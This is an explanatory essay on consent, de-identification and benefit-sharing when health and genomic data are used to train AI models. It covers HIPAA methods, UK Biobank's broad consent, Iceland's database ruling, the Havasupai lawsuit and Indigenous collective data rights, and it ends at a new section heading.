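# Consent and benefit-sharing for health and genomic data used to train AI

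## How health and genomic data become training data

AI developers now train models on hospital records, scans and genomes from millions of people. Most of this data was collected for other purposes. A hospital codes a diagnosis for billing, a radiologist dictates a report for the treating doctor, and a biobank (a store of samples and health data for research) takes blood from volunteers for studies that its founders could only partly foresee. Researchers call the reuse of data for a new purpose secondary use. Consent and benefit-sharing arrangements determine who must agree to that use, who may refuse it, and what the people whose data is used receive in return.

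Much of the current interest comes from foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The paper that introduced the term, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), listed the medical data these models could use: X-rays, ultrasound video, tables of health records, clinical notes, electrocardiograms and genetic data.

### What the data look like

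Coded records are the most orderly kind of health data. In the International Classification of Diseases, for instance, type 2 diabetes has the code E11, so a patient's medical history can be stored as a list of codes and dates. Clinical notes include details that codes omit, such as a doctor's doubts or a patient's trouble at home, but they also contain names and places in the middle of sentences, which software meant to remove them can miss. Scans and monitor readings add images and time series. Genomic data record a person's DNA, either at selected positions or in full.

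Large collections combine several kinds of data. MIMIC, a de-identified set of critical-care records from a Boston hospital, includes diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and free-text discharge summaries, and *MMTA* (2026), a test of AI models on mixed data, pairs its chest X-rays with radiology reports and six vital signs. According to *Tracing the Genetic Footprints of the UK National Health Service* (2026), UK Biobank holds genetic data, physical and cognitive measurements, biochemical assays and long-running health records on about 500,000 volunteers, who were aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010.

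Three recent models used health data from between about 400,000 and 57 million people. Delphi-2M used the coded disease histories of 402,799 UK Biobank participants, along with their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, but no genomes (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*). Apollo used 25 billion records, including images and text, from 7.2 million patients in one large US hospital system over more than three decades (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*). Foresight, a project of two London universities that was on hold in July 2025, used de-identified data on about 57 million people in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data included over 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations,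 between November 2018 and December 2023.

### From the ward to the model

When a 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath and spends four days in intensive care, the hospital's computers log every order, result, drug and transfer, with the time of each. Before researchers outside her care team see any of this data, the hospital normally removes information that could identify her.

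In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) sets the standard for de-identifying records. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. It removes her name, telephone number, medical record number, and the day and month of her admission, but keeps the year. It also keeps her age, which would be recorded as "90 or older" if she were 90 or above. It may keep the first three digits of her postal code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Under Expert Determination, someone with statistical training judges that the risk of an expected recipient identifying her is very small, and documents the analysis.

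HHS acknowledges that neither method eliminates the risk of re-identification. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers names fingerprints and voice prints but not DNA, so it is debatable whether a genome falls under its catch-all for any other unique "characteristic". Rich health records raise similar doubts in England. According to ZME Science, Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, told reporters that nobody could be completely certain that a person in the Foresight data would go unrecognised.

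Because of that remaining risk, the data next goes into a secure data environment, a controlled computing platform where approved researchers can analyse records without taking them away. In NHS England's version, the de-identified records and any models trained there stay on the platform. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power for Foresight, but NHS England reports that neither company could see the data, the model or its outputs. Other custodians release copies under contract. For example, researchers with the right credentials can obtain MIMIC after signing a data use agreement.

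Before training, health records are converted into a form a model can process. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) turned each of 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems into a sequence of tokens, the units a model reads. Each sequence opens with the patient's age, sex, race, ethnicity and type of admission. The events of the stay follow in order, with one token for each, such as an albumin test ordered, a transfer out of the emergency department, or an oxygen reading in the lowest tenth of all such readings. The vocabulary has 1,344 tokens.

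The model then assigns a probability to every possible next event at each point in the sequence. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns, to reduce the sum of −log *p*(next event | all earlier events) over all the stays. If the model gave a low probability to an event that happened to her, that event adds a large term to the sum and leads to a correspondingly large correction. Burkhart and colleagues' model has 76.9 million weights, and her four days shift them by tiny amounts. No row in the finished file corresponds to her, although models sometimes retain a record closely enough to reproduce it, a fault called memorisation.

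Projects differ greatly in what they release. Nothing from Foresight is released without oversight. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studied the inner workings of a disease model on UK Biobank data, kept the individual records in the governed environment and released only code, templates, model-analysis outputs and aggregate results that had passed a privacy screen. Burkhart and colleagues moved model weights instead of records. Each hospital trained its own copy of the model, and a central server averaged the copies and sent the average back to the hospitals for another round. Open models are the least restricted, since any developer can download their weights. Hughes (2026), in *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*, reports that Google launched one for health developers, MedGemma 2, on 3 December 2026.

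### Where training departs from an ordinary study

An ordinary medical study has a question, a protocol and an end, so a volunteer can read a description of it and decide whether to take part. Nobody can write such a description for a foundation model, because its uses depend on what later developers think of. Zhang and colleagues tested Apollo on 322 tasks, from forecasting new diseases to predicting hospital operations. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that models like Delphi-2M could inform insurers and policymakers as well as doctors, which a volunteer in 2006 probably did not picture. In the commentary *Informed Consent, Redefined*, Kondrup, a computer science student, argues that even consent to a specific purpose becomes unclear, because a patient's data feeds into all of a model's future predictions. She describes models as continually evolving, which overstates the case for those whose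 weights stay fixed after training, but her point about purpose still applies to them.

UK Biobank participants may withdraw at any time, and a custodian can delete their records so that no future study includes them. Deleting the records does not change models already trained on them, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult. Published averages also remain after a withdrawal, but they are fixed summaries of a group, whereas a model keeps producing predictions about new patients for as long as someone runs it.

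UK Biobank restricts access to the records used to train Delphi-2M, but the model itself is easy to copy. Its roughly 2.2 million weights take up less than nine megabytes at the precision its developers used, small enough to attach to an email. Shmatko and colleagues have already shared the weights with research partners in Denmark and tested them, unchanged, on registry data for 1.93 million people. Once a developer posts weights openly, no custodian can recall the copies.

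Genomic data poses a problem that predates AI, because one person's sequence discloses facts about relatives who never consented. A parent and child share half their DNA, and full siblings share about half on average. If one sister withdraws from a database and the other stays, much of the first sister's genome remains in it. In *Guidance for Informed Consent in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, Cambon-Thomsen, Chassang and colleagues (2024) extend this point to groups and whole communities, and conclude that rules for genetic data have to consider the group as well as the individual.

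### Kinds of permission

Specific consent covers one described study, and any other use requires new consent. It gives people the most exact control of any form of consent, but it is the least suited to foundation models.

With broad consent, a participant agrees once to a wide range of future research under stated governance, such as review by an ethics committee. The participant accepts this oversight instead of receiving a description of each project.

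Dynamic consent lets people use a website or app to see how their data is used and to change their choices over time. Cambon-Thomsen and colleagues favour combining broad and dynamic consent for genetic research, provided people get information they can understand.

Under an opt-out, custodians use a person's data unless that person objects. Silence counts as permission, so it matters a great deal whether people know they can object and how easily they can do it. The European Health Data Space, the European Union's scheme for reusing health records, uses an opt-out.

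In a data trust, trustees hold data rights for the members and owe them a legal duty of loyalty and care. The trustees negotiate with developers on the members' behalf. A data cooperative is similar, but its members own it and vote on its rules.

Collective rights are the claim of a people or community to decide what happens to data about it, in addition to each member's own choice. Where a community holds such rights, a volunteer's consent is necessary but may not be enough. Indigenous peoples have done the most to develop this idea.

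Benefit-sharing means returning part of the value made from data to those who supplied it, as money, services, access, data or research capacity. It is separate from consent, because people can consent freely and get nothing back, or benefit from data used without their consent.

### Consent as ethics and consent as law

Research ethics treats consent as a matter of respect, because people should decide what others do with their bodies and private information. Data protection law more narrowly requires an organisation to have a valid ground for processing personal data. Consent is one of six such grounds under the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. Processing health data requires an additional ground, according to the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England.

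Britain's data protection regulator and the Health Research Authority both "strongly recommend" against using consent as the legal ground for processing data in research, according to NHS guidance for technology developers. Under that guidance, universities and NHS bodies should instead rely on a "task in the public interest", and the University of Oxford gives its researchers the same advice. Researchers at these institutions still often seek consent, for ethical reasons and because English common law has its own duty of confidentiality. A patient may therefore sign a consent form for a study even though consent is not the legal ground for processing their data.

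Approved bodies can also set aside the confidentiality requirement. *MedFeat* (2026), a study of prediction from tables of patient data, used a database of Oxfordshire hospital records. The Health Research Authority, its Confidentiality Advisory Group and an ethics committee had approved the database "as a deidentified database without individual consent".

American law produces a similar result through different rules. Once a hospital has de-identified a record by either HIPAA method, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use. For identifiable records, HHS's *Research*, guidance last revised in 2003, describes several ways to proceed without each patient's authorisation. A hospital can share a "limited data set", which leaves out certain direct identifiers, if the recipient agrees not to identify or contact anyone. Or a review board can waive authorisation if it finds that the risk to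 privacy is minimal, that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and that it could not go ahead without the information. The need for a waiver is easy to show when there are millions of patients to contact. The finding of minimal risk depends partly on a written promise not to pass the information on, but the guidance does not mention AI models and so leaves unclear whether the promise covers their weights.

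Federally funded research on identifiable data also falls under the Common Rule, the US regulation on human research subjects, which has its own waiver. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Data Procurement and Consent* that some AI training data come from trial participants who agreed to future uses, and some from patients who saw at most a general notice about research when they registered at the hospital. They urge investigators to find better ways of telling patients about AI projects, even when a review board has waived consent.

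Delphi-2M was trained on data from British volunteers who had given written informed consent, and tested on Danish data from people who had not signed up for research. Both uses were lawful. For the Danish test, Shmatko and colleagues relied on data protection law and the confidentiality rules of Statistics Denmark, because the Danish act on ethics review does not apply to that kind of registry analysis.

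### Four tests

Legality therefore settles rather little about which arrangement is best. Four tests allow a fuller comparison: scale, privacy, representativeness and capability.

Scale concerns whether an arrangement can supply a training set as large as developers want. UK Biobank sent about 9.2 million invitations to recruit its half million volunteers, while Apollo's developers had records from 7.2 million patients of a single hospital system. Privacy concerns the risk that someone learns facts about a person from the data or from the model. Representativeness is how closely the people in the data resemble the people the model will be used for. About 5% of the people UK Biobank invited took part, and they are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population.

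Capability, or how well the resulting model performs, can conflict with privacy, since HHS accepts that de-identification loses information and may make the data less useful. Capability also does not rise in proportion to the amount of training data. Burkhart and colleagues scored their models by the probability of ranking a patient who later has an event above one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pooling the records of all three health systems raised the average score only from 0.810 to 0.816. Training across hospitals helped most where a hospital had little data of its own. With about 3,000 local training examples, a model trained only on that hospital's patients was competitive.

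## Broad consent and the first national biobanks, 1998 to 2018

Specific consent works when researchers know what they will study, but the planners of the first national biobanks did not know this. They meant to collect data on a large population, follow its health for decades, and let researchers bring questions that nobody had yet thought to ask. *The biobank consent debate* (2018) gives the practical objection that biobank research is so large, varied and long-lasting that seeking consent for each project becomes costly and burdensome. Repeated requests also exclude people whom researchers cannot reach, and Nogel (2026) warns in *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI* that their absence may bias the sample.

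Iceland's parliament avoided the cost by asking nobody.

### Iceland's Health Sector Database

Guðmundsson's *The Icelandic Health Sector Database* recounts that on 17 December 1998 Iceland's parliament approved a law for a central database of the nation's medical records. In January 2000 the health minister licensed Íslensk erfðagreining, a subsidiary of the biotechnology firm deCODE Genetics, to build and run it. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the government gave deCODE exclusive access to the medical records, family trees and genetic information of all 270,000 Icelanders.

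The scheme relied on presumed consent, and anyone who objected could opt out by notifying the Medical Director of Health. For everyone else, hospital staff would encrypt the patient's identity number with a one-way code before sending the records on, and the data protection authority would encrypt it again. The company could then link the records to genealogical and genetic databases, provided nobody could trace the results to an individual.

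In February 2000 the guardian of Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, a girl born in 1985, asked the Medical Director to keep the records of Ragnhildur's father, who had died in 1991, out of the database. The Medical Director refused because the law gave relatives no such right. Ragnhildur won her case in the Icelandic Supreme Court in 2003 (*Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland*).

The judges held that she could not object on her father's behalf, since personal rights lapse at death. But she had a privacy interest of her own, because someone could infer from his records hereditary traits that she might share. They accepted that the encryption could be practically unbreakable, but were troubled by the information it left readable. The law allowed the database to include a patient's age, town, marital status, education and profession, together with a particular disease, and this combination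 might be enough to identify someone. The government pointed to the committees that would supervise the company. The judges replied that the constitution required parliament itself to set definite limits, and that officials working under a vague law could change their own rules later.

The Icelandic Supreme Court found the database's safeguards inadequate but left presumed consent in place. It held that giving records to a private company without explicit consent did not necessarily breach the constitution. Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement*, called it a triumphant day for the project's opponents, though the ruling was narrower than that suggests. Nobody had begun compiling the database when the court ruled, and deCODE never built it.

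### What UK Biobank's volunteers signed

UK Biobank volunteers gave consent in person at an assessment centre, where they read a series of statements on a touch-screen, pressed "I agree" to each, and signed on a computer pad. The statements in UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006) describe a resource for research to "improve the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness" and to promote health throughout society. Volunteers allowed UK Biobank to store and use their samples, medical records and other information "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)".

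According to UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010), volunteers could skip a question or a measurement, but to join, they had to agree to give blood and open their medical records, and they could not permit some types of research and refuse others. Some people had asked to choose among types of research when UK Biobank consulted the public beforehand, as the philosopher Barn points out in *Consent and its discontents* (2025).

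The form mentions companies only in passing, where the volunteer accepts that there will be no payment if research leads to a commercial treatment. The 2010 leaflet lists "commercial companies looking for new treatments" among possible users. UK Biobank's *Further Information Leaflet* (2009), a longer document for people who wanted more detail, uses the broader phrase "pharmaceutical and other health-based companies" and warns that nobody could predict every use of the samples. In both leaflets, UK Biobank promises that insurers and employers will not receive "any individual's information, samples or test results".

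The documents differ on ownership. Volunteers who signed the form agreed to "relinquish all rights to these samples", but the form has no equivalent wording about data. Under the 2010 leaflet, they transfer "all property and intellectual property rights in their samples and data". The 2009 leaflet limits the transfer to samples but calls UK Biobank the legal owner of the data as well. Ownership of the samples may have looked like the question to settle in 2006 because blood samples run out, but AI developers want the data.

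UK Biobank volunteers could withdraw at one of three levels. Under "no further contact", UK Biobank stopped writing to and calling the person but continued to collect their health records. Under "no further access", it also stopped collecting records, but researchers kept what they already had. Under "no further use", it withdrew the data from researchers and destroyed the samples it could trace, but according to its leaflet, it could not remove anyone's data from analyses already done.

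### How broad consent works

Once participants have signed the consent form, other people decide which studies can use their data. A research team applies to UK Biobank with a planned study, which needs scientific and ethics approval, and a committee of UK Biobank's board decides on access. The researchers undertake not to identify or contact participants. They must also publish their results and return any new measurements to the database so that other teams can use them. UK Biobank lists the approved projects publicly. Its Ethics and Governance Framework commits it to asking participants again if it wants to do something outside the original consent.

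Family doctors control their own patients' files, and Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, report that only a minority of the doctors had agreed to release the data to UK Biobank, even though the patients had consented. Barn describes a recent change that lets UK Biobank obtain these records without going through each practice.

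This arrangement relies mainly on the access committee, which does not aim to be strict. Barn quotes people involved with UK Biobank describing access to data as "relatively permissive". They say the committee checks that a study is viable and meets the requirements, and looks more closely at contentious proposals and requests for samples, which researchers use up. An independent Ethics and Governance Council used to oversee the whole process, but UK Biobank has since replaced it with an in-house advisory committee. Approval also does not control what happens to copies of the data afterwards, as shown by reports in April 2026 that participants' de-identified data was on sale online.

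*The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the promise to ask again was tested when UK Biobank wanted tissue that hospitals had kept from participants' old biopsies. UK Biobank's ethics council asked the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, whether permission to see medical records included the tissue stored with them. The consent form did not mention such tissue, and about half the participants in an internal survey had not realised that their records might include any. The regulator replied that consent should ensure that people are not surprised by what researchers do, so UK Biobank might need to ask again.

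Thompson and colleagues, working for UK Biobank's ethics committee, discussed consent with 94 participants in 12 focus groups. Hardly anyone wanted another consent form. Some had forgotten giving UK Biobank access to their medical records, but did not mind when they learned they had. Several worried that repeated requests would waste money or drive people out of the study. "Leave it up to them, it's their job," one participant said of decisions about controversial research. Thompson and colleagues conclude that participants see consent as the start of a relationship in which the biobank makes the ethical decisions.

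That is good evidence about tissue but weaker evidence about AI companies, which were not the subject. The participants were probably keener on UK Biobank than most, and 90 of the 94 were white. Their trust also depended partly on circumstances. One participant said they trusted it partly because there had been no scandal, and the last group met in August 2023, three months before the *Observer* newspaper reported that insurers had been using the data.

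### Recognition in law and medical ethics

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted its first declaration on health databases in 2002 and rewrote it in Taipei in 2016. The *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) allows people to consent to many unspecified uses if they first learn the database's purpose, risks, access rules and governance, and whether companies will use it. They may later change their minds, but only about future uses. The declaration is not legally binding. The Association is now revising it again, and its *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026) lists AI and genomics among the reasons.

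The EU's GDPR requires consent to be specific, but recital 33, one of the explanatory passages that precede the regulation's binding articles, accepts that scientists often cannot identify all their purposes when they collect data. It therefore allows people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research", in keeping with recognised ethical standards. Rothstein and colleagues stress that the areas and types of question must still be reasonably definite, so people cannot consent to any research whatever. How definite they must be is still disputed. When the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the Luxembourg National Data Service asked it to explain how recital 33 fits with the requirement for specific consent.

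The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on scientific research accept broad consent with safeguards, alone or combined with dynamic consent, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. Company-funded work can qualify as scientific research. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Board counts a drug company's clinical trial as scientific research, but not a retailer's analysis of its own sales for marketing. A company training a general health model falls between these two examples.

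Britain has put the recital's idea into binding law. Since 5 February 2026, consent to "an area of scientific research" can be valid under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* even if the research purposes cannot be fully identified at the time. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that the request must meet recognised ethical standards and that, where feasible, people must be able to agree to only part of the research. Commercial research can also count as scientific, according to the Act's official notes.

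UK Biobank's legal grounds for processing data under the GDPR are legitimate interests and public interest in health research, rather than consent. But in a letter to participants about the GDPR, it listed six criteria for explicit consent and explained how its recruitment had met them. A participant could easily have concluded that their consent was the legal basis.

American regulators added a formal broad consent option to the Common Rule in a revision published in January 2017 (Bloomberg Law, *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule*, 2017). Researchers could use it from 2018. It lets people consent to later studies of their identifiable data and samples, and that consent can last indefinitely.

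Few American researchers seem to have taken up broad consent. Rothstein and colleagues suggest this is because de-identified records and samples need no consent. Asking also carries a risk, because once a person has refused broad consent, a review board cannot waive consent for that person's identifiable data. Broad consent relaxed a strict rule in Europe, whereas American researchers already had a looser option.

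### Can people consent to the unknown?

Philosophers began objecting to broad consent well before foundation models existed. Heather Widdows, Emma Bullock and Sean Cordell argued that neither the biobank nor the volunteer knows what later projects will involve, so the volunteer cannot be informed about them. On this view, the volunteer's signature may record generosity or trust, but it is not informed consent. The legal scholars Caulfield and Murdoch (2017), in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, thought the problem would probably get worse as biobanks became more commercial and more people claimed continuing rights over what they had given.

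Rothstein and colleagues imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives researchers a blood sample and access to her present and future medical records. Years later, the records may include a mental illness, an addiction or domestic violence. She agreed to disclose these before they happened, and probably no longer remembers doing so. Rothstein and colleagues would limit access to identifiable future records to a fixed period, such as five years, after which researchers would have to ask again.

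Defenders of broad consent reply that no consent covers every detail. A patient who agrees to an operation knows its purpose and main risks, but does not need to know which suture the surgeon will use. Similarly, a volunteer can know what sort of research the biobank supports, who may apply, what might go wrong and who will decide. Defenders say this is enough for a real choice because the volunteer is agreeing to a system of governance, and the individual studies are details within it. Broad consent in this sense has limits, and *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (Van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from "blanket consent", which permits any future use.

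The defence succeeds as an argument about what consent can be, but the evidence that volunteers understand the governance they are agreeing to is weaker. In a survey at a Canadian hospital, *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, 87% of biobank donors recalled from the consent discussion that they were donating biological material, but only 20% recalled that for-profit drug companies might use it. Nogel cites a review of American studies in which support for broad consent was often higher when it was the only option, and fell when people could choose something more detailed or learned that companies might have access. High sign-up rates are therefore limited evidence that volunteers understand broad consent or prefer it to the alternatives.

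Widdows also argued that if people are consenting to governance, their consent is only as good as that governance, a point that defenders of broad consent have to accept. Iceland's judges had reasoned similarly about supervision without firm rules.

Barn makes a different criticism, based on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that people consent to an act under a particular description. If that description misleads them, their consent does not cover what actually happens. UK Biobank described commercial research to volunteers as a search for treatments. It later approved access for insurers that trained risk-prediction algorithms on the data, and for consumer DNA-testing companies such as 23andMe. Barn concludes that many volunteers did not validly consent to these uses, and that some of the uses may fall outside UK Biobank's stated purpose.

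UK Biobank rejects this. Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge* reports that its chief executive, Rory Collins, called the *Observer*'s account of the insurers "extremely misleading". The organisation maintains that volunteers agreed to health-related research in the public interest by all kinds of approved researchers, including commercial ones. The form's wording is that broad, and UK Biobank also kept the letter of its promise about insurers, which covered information about identifiable individuals. But someone who read in 2010 that companies would be looking for new treatments, and that insurers would not get anyone's results, had little reason to expect insurers among the researchers.

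### A 2006 signature and a commercial model

Neither the consent form nor the leaflets mention machine learning. That alone does not determine whether the consent covers it, since they do not mention most of the methods that researchers have since used on the data. A model that university researchers train to predict disease, such as Delphi-2M, fits easily within "health-related research".

A commercial foundation model fits broad consent less well. Training it may count as research, but selling its predictions to hospitals is a business, and the company need not be looking for treatments. The model can also be used for purposes that no committee approved. Barn gives an example that predates foundation models. In 2015, a researcher obtained UK Biobank data to study the genetics of traits including height and cognitive ability. Researchers then trained a predictor on almost the entire cohort,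 and the researcher who had obtained the data co-founded Genomic Prediction, an American company that screens embryos during fertility treatment. The company now offers screening only for disease risk. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, gained access to UK Biobank data in 2023 and has told prospective customers that its methods could add more than six IQ points.

An access committee can judge whether a proposed study is health research. It has much less control over how a predictor built in the study is used afterwards, and with a general-purpose model it would have to foresee many more uses. The leaflet's warning about withdrawal also becomes ambiguous, because a developer could call a trained model an analysis "already done".

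If the Human Tissue Authority's reasoning applied to data, a commercial foundation model would probably fail, because many people who signed consent forms in 2006 would be surprised by it. The reasoning has no legal force here, since the regulator's powers cover tissue and UK Biobank does not rely on consent as its ground for processing data. Participants might also be unconcerned, as they were about the biopsies. Nobody has shown that they would be, and their reaction could well depend on which company wanted the data.

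American lawyers have started to warn their clients about old consent forms. According to Healthcare Law Insights' *Before AI Meets Your Biobank* (2026), permission for "future research" may not cover commercial AI, because American law requires consent to be informed and specific. The advice is prudent but overstates the law, because the Common Rule has allowed broad consent since 2018. The problem is clearer for patients whose doctors sequenced their genomes for treatment. Their original consent rarely anticipated model training, according to *Rethinking scale in AI-driven genomic medicine*, and unlike biobank volunteers, they had not chosen to join a research resource.

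Nogel, a Hungarian legal scholar, argues that Recital 33 allows consent forms to omit purposes that nobody yet knows, but not those an organisation can already foresee. UK Biobank could hardly have described a foundation model in 2006, whereas a biobank recruiting today could. Nogel wants biobanks to disclose model training, automated reanalysis of genomes, any commercial involvement and any transfers abroad in their new forms. She would not require new consent for every analysis. A change in a model's main purpose, or its move from research into clinical use, would trigger a fresh review and sometimes a new choice for participants. A public register would list each project and describe its AI functions before anyone accessed the data.

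Nogel's immediate concern is a 2025 Hungarian law that allows broad consent for medical research of "national strategic significance" and requires participants to accept that they will learn nothing from the results. She objects that a model may later find something serious and treatable in a stored genome, and that the research rules provide no way to tell the person. She proposes that independent clinicians confirm such a finding and that an intermediary or the person's doctor then tell the person, if they have asked to know.

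Newer British wording is more open about companies. Our Future Health's *Participant information* (2024) tells volunteers that a charity runs the large new health study in partnership with the government, the NHS, other charities and the life sciences industry. Cancer Research UK, which supported UK Biobank from its early years, now requires the studies it funds to say in their consent clauses that samples and data may be shared with other organisations, including companies and organisations abroad, for other health-related research. According to its *Making data count with broad consent* (2026), Cancer Research UK updated the policy in April 2026 and is piloting the clause this year. Under these terms a company could train a model on the data, but volunteers would have to infer this from the words "health-related research", much as UK Biobank's volunteers did.

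## Collective rights and Indigenous data governance, from the 1990s

A broadly worded consent form had already led to a lawsuit in Arizona by the time UK Biobank recruited its first volunteers in 2006. The plaintiffs were Havasupai, from a tribe of about 650 registered members who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Individual members objected to what researchers had done with their blood. The tribe also claimed an injury to itself as a people, which a consent form signed by an individual does not address.

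### The Havasupai samples

The fullest account of the facts is in the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The case had not gone to trial, and the judges had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the Havasupai. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU) who had worked with the Havasupai since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai probably would not be interested, but he did not rule it out. Almost immediately she applied for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe, and she received it.

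The Havasupai tribal council approved research on diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that the consent form allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", although the Havasupai understood that the project was about diabetes. The court counted more than 200 people who gave blood between 1990 and 1992. Other accounts put the number as high as 400 and disagree about whether everyone signed the consent form. In return, ASU let 15 members of the tribe take some summer courses for free.

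The diabetes work soon ended. Markow reported in November 1991 that the Havasupai varied too little genetically to support a genetic explanation of the disease. Researchers at ASU and elsewhere kept using the samples, which went into at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers. Some of the papers dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding, or ancient migrations from Asia to North America. The migration papers conflicted with the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon.

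Martin found out about the other research in 2002. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended an ASU student's dissertation defence, asked how he had obtained the donors' permission, and got an equivocal answer. Two months later the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation.

Tilousi and 51 others sued for the distress the research had caused them. Their lawyers wrote that many of them were now afraid to visit the health clinic or to give blood for a diagnosis. The tribe sued separately for $50 million, alleging an invasion of its "cultural and religious privacy". It also tried to sue on behalf of every member who had taken part, as a government can sometimes do for its citizens, but a federal court dismissed that claim. A state court then threw out both cases because the claimants had not given facts to support the sums they sought, which it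 thought Arizona's rules on suing public bodies required. An appeals court revived the cases in November 2008.

The parties settled in April 2010. The university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 individual members of the tribe, according to a *New York Times* report in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) also announced a formal apology, the return of the blood samples to the tribe, scholarships at three state universities, and a plan to seek outside funding to build a clinic and a high school.

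No court ruled on whether the consent was adequate. Markow has said that she had permission for wider genetic studies, and the consent form gives her a real argument about schizophrenia, which is clearly a behavioural or medical disorder. The form hardly covers research on ancient migration. The council's approval covered neither topic. So whether the schizophrenia research had adequate consent depends partly on whose permission counts, the donor's or the tribe's. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, concluded that the settlement left open what would count as adequate consent to unrelated future studies.

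Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argued that researchers should count group, cultural and dignitary harms among the risks of a study. The Havasupai case involved all three. A paper about inbreeding among the Havasupai affects how people see members who never gave blood, a migration theory contradicts what the tribe teaches about its origins, and using people's blood without their permission wrongs them even if it causes no other harm. Removing the donors' names prevents none of this. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that a collection that keeps its group labels can still stigmatise the group.

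### A global project and a local ban

Population geneticists proposed the Human Genome Diversity Project in 1991 to study genetic variation among peoples worldwide. *Reflections on the Human Genome Diversity Project* (Ramachandran and Rosenberg, 2026) reports interviews with three of its leaders about what went wrong. A workshop in 1992 suggested sampling 25 people from each of 400 populations. Another workshop that October called groups that seemed likely to disappear "isolates of historical interest". The Rural Advancement Foundation International, an activist organisation, seized on the phrase, and in December 1993 the World Council of Indigenous Peoples condemned the "vampire project".

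Commercial fears made things worse. In 1995 the US government obtained a patent based on a cell line from the Hagahai, a people of Papua New Guinea, and the activists blamed the Diversity Project. Henry Greely, a law professor who worked on the project, says the project had nothing to do with the patent and the anthropologist behind the patent wanted any royalties to go to the Hagahai. Even on his account, an American agency held the rights, and the Hagahai had to rely on its promise to share any royalties.

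In 1997 the project's North American committee published a model ethical protocol under which researchers would obtain consent from each donor and from the population, through the population's own authorities where it had them. By then the project was struggling for money, and it never won significant government funding. In 2002 its supporters instead released DNA from 1,064 cell lines that many laboratories had contributed.

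Researchers still make heavy use of those cell lines, which come from 52 populations. The University of Washington's *An Initiative-funded team examines the ethics of a key genomic dataset* (2025) describes how a research consortium on genetic risk scores hesitated over whether to keep using them as a reference panel. Stephanie Fullerton, the bioethicist leading the team, says that many routine users do not know about the controversy. She thinks scientists should better control, or perhaps curtail, continued use where it is hard to establish what donors were told at the time. Her team wants Indigenous scholars to respond to its findings before it makes a recommendation.

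In 2002 the Navajo Nation, whose territory includes part of Arizona, imposed a moratorium on genetic research on its reservation because it had no comprehensive policy for governing such work. A moratorium leaves researchers much less to interpret than a consent form does, but it also blocks research that Navajo people might want. A specialist in how genes affect the response to drugs told KNAU (2021), an Arizona radio station, that research in this field could help tribal communities get the right medicines and doses, but that the ban prevented it in the Navajo Nation.

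Opinion in the Navajo Nation has shifted faster than policy. Fifteen years after the moratorium on genetic research began, the Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported near-consensus for allowing the research among the leaders, scientists and medicine men at a workshop. Diné College's *Voices of the Diné Summit Spotlights Genetic Research and Indigenous Health* (2025) shows that people were still debating the moratorium in May 2025.

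### From protest to principles

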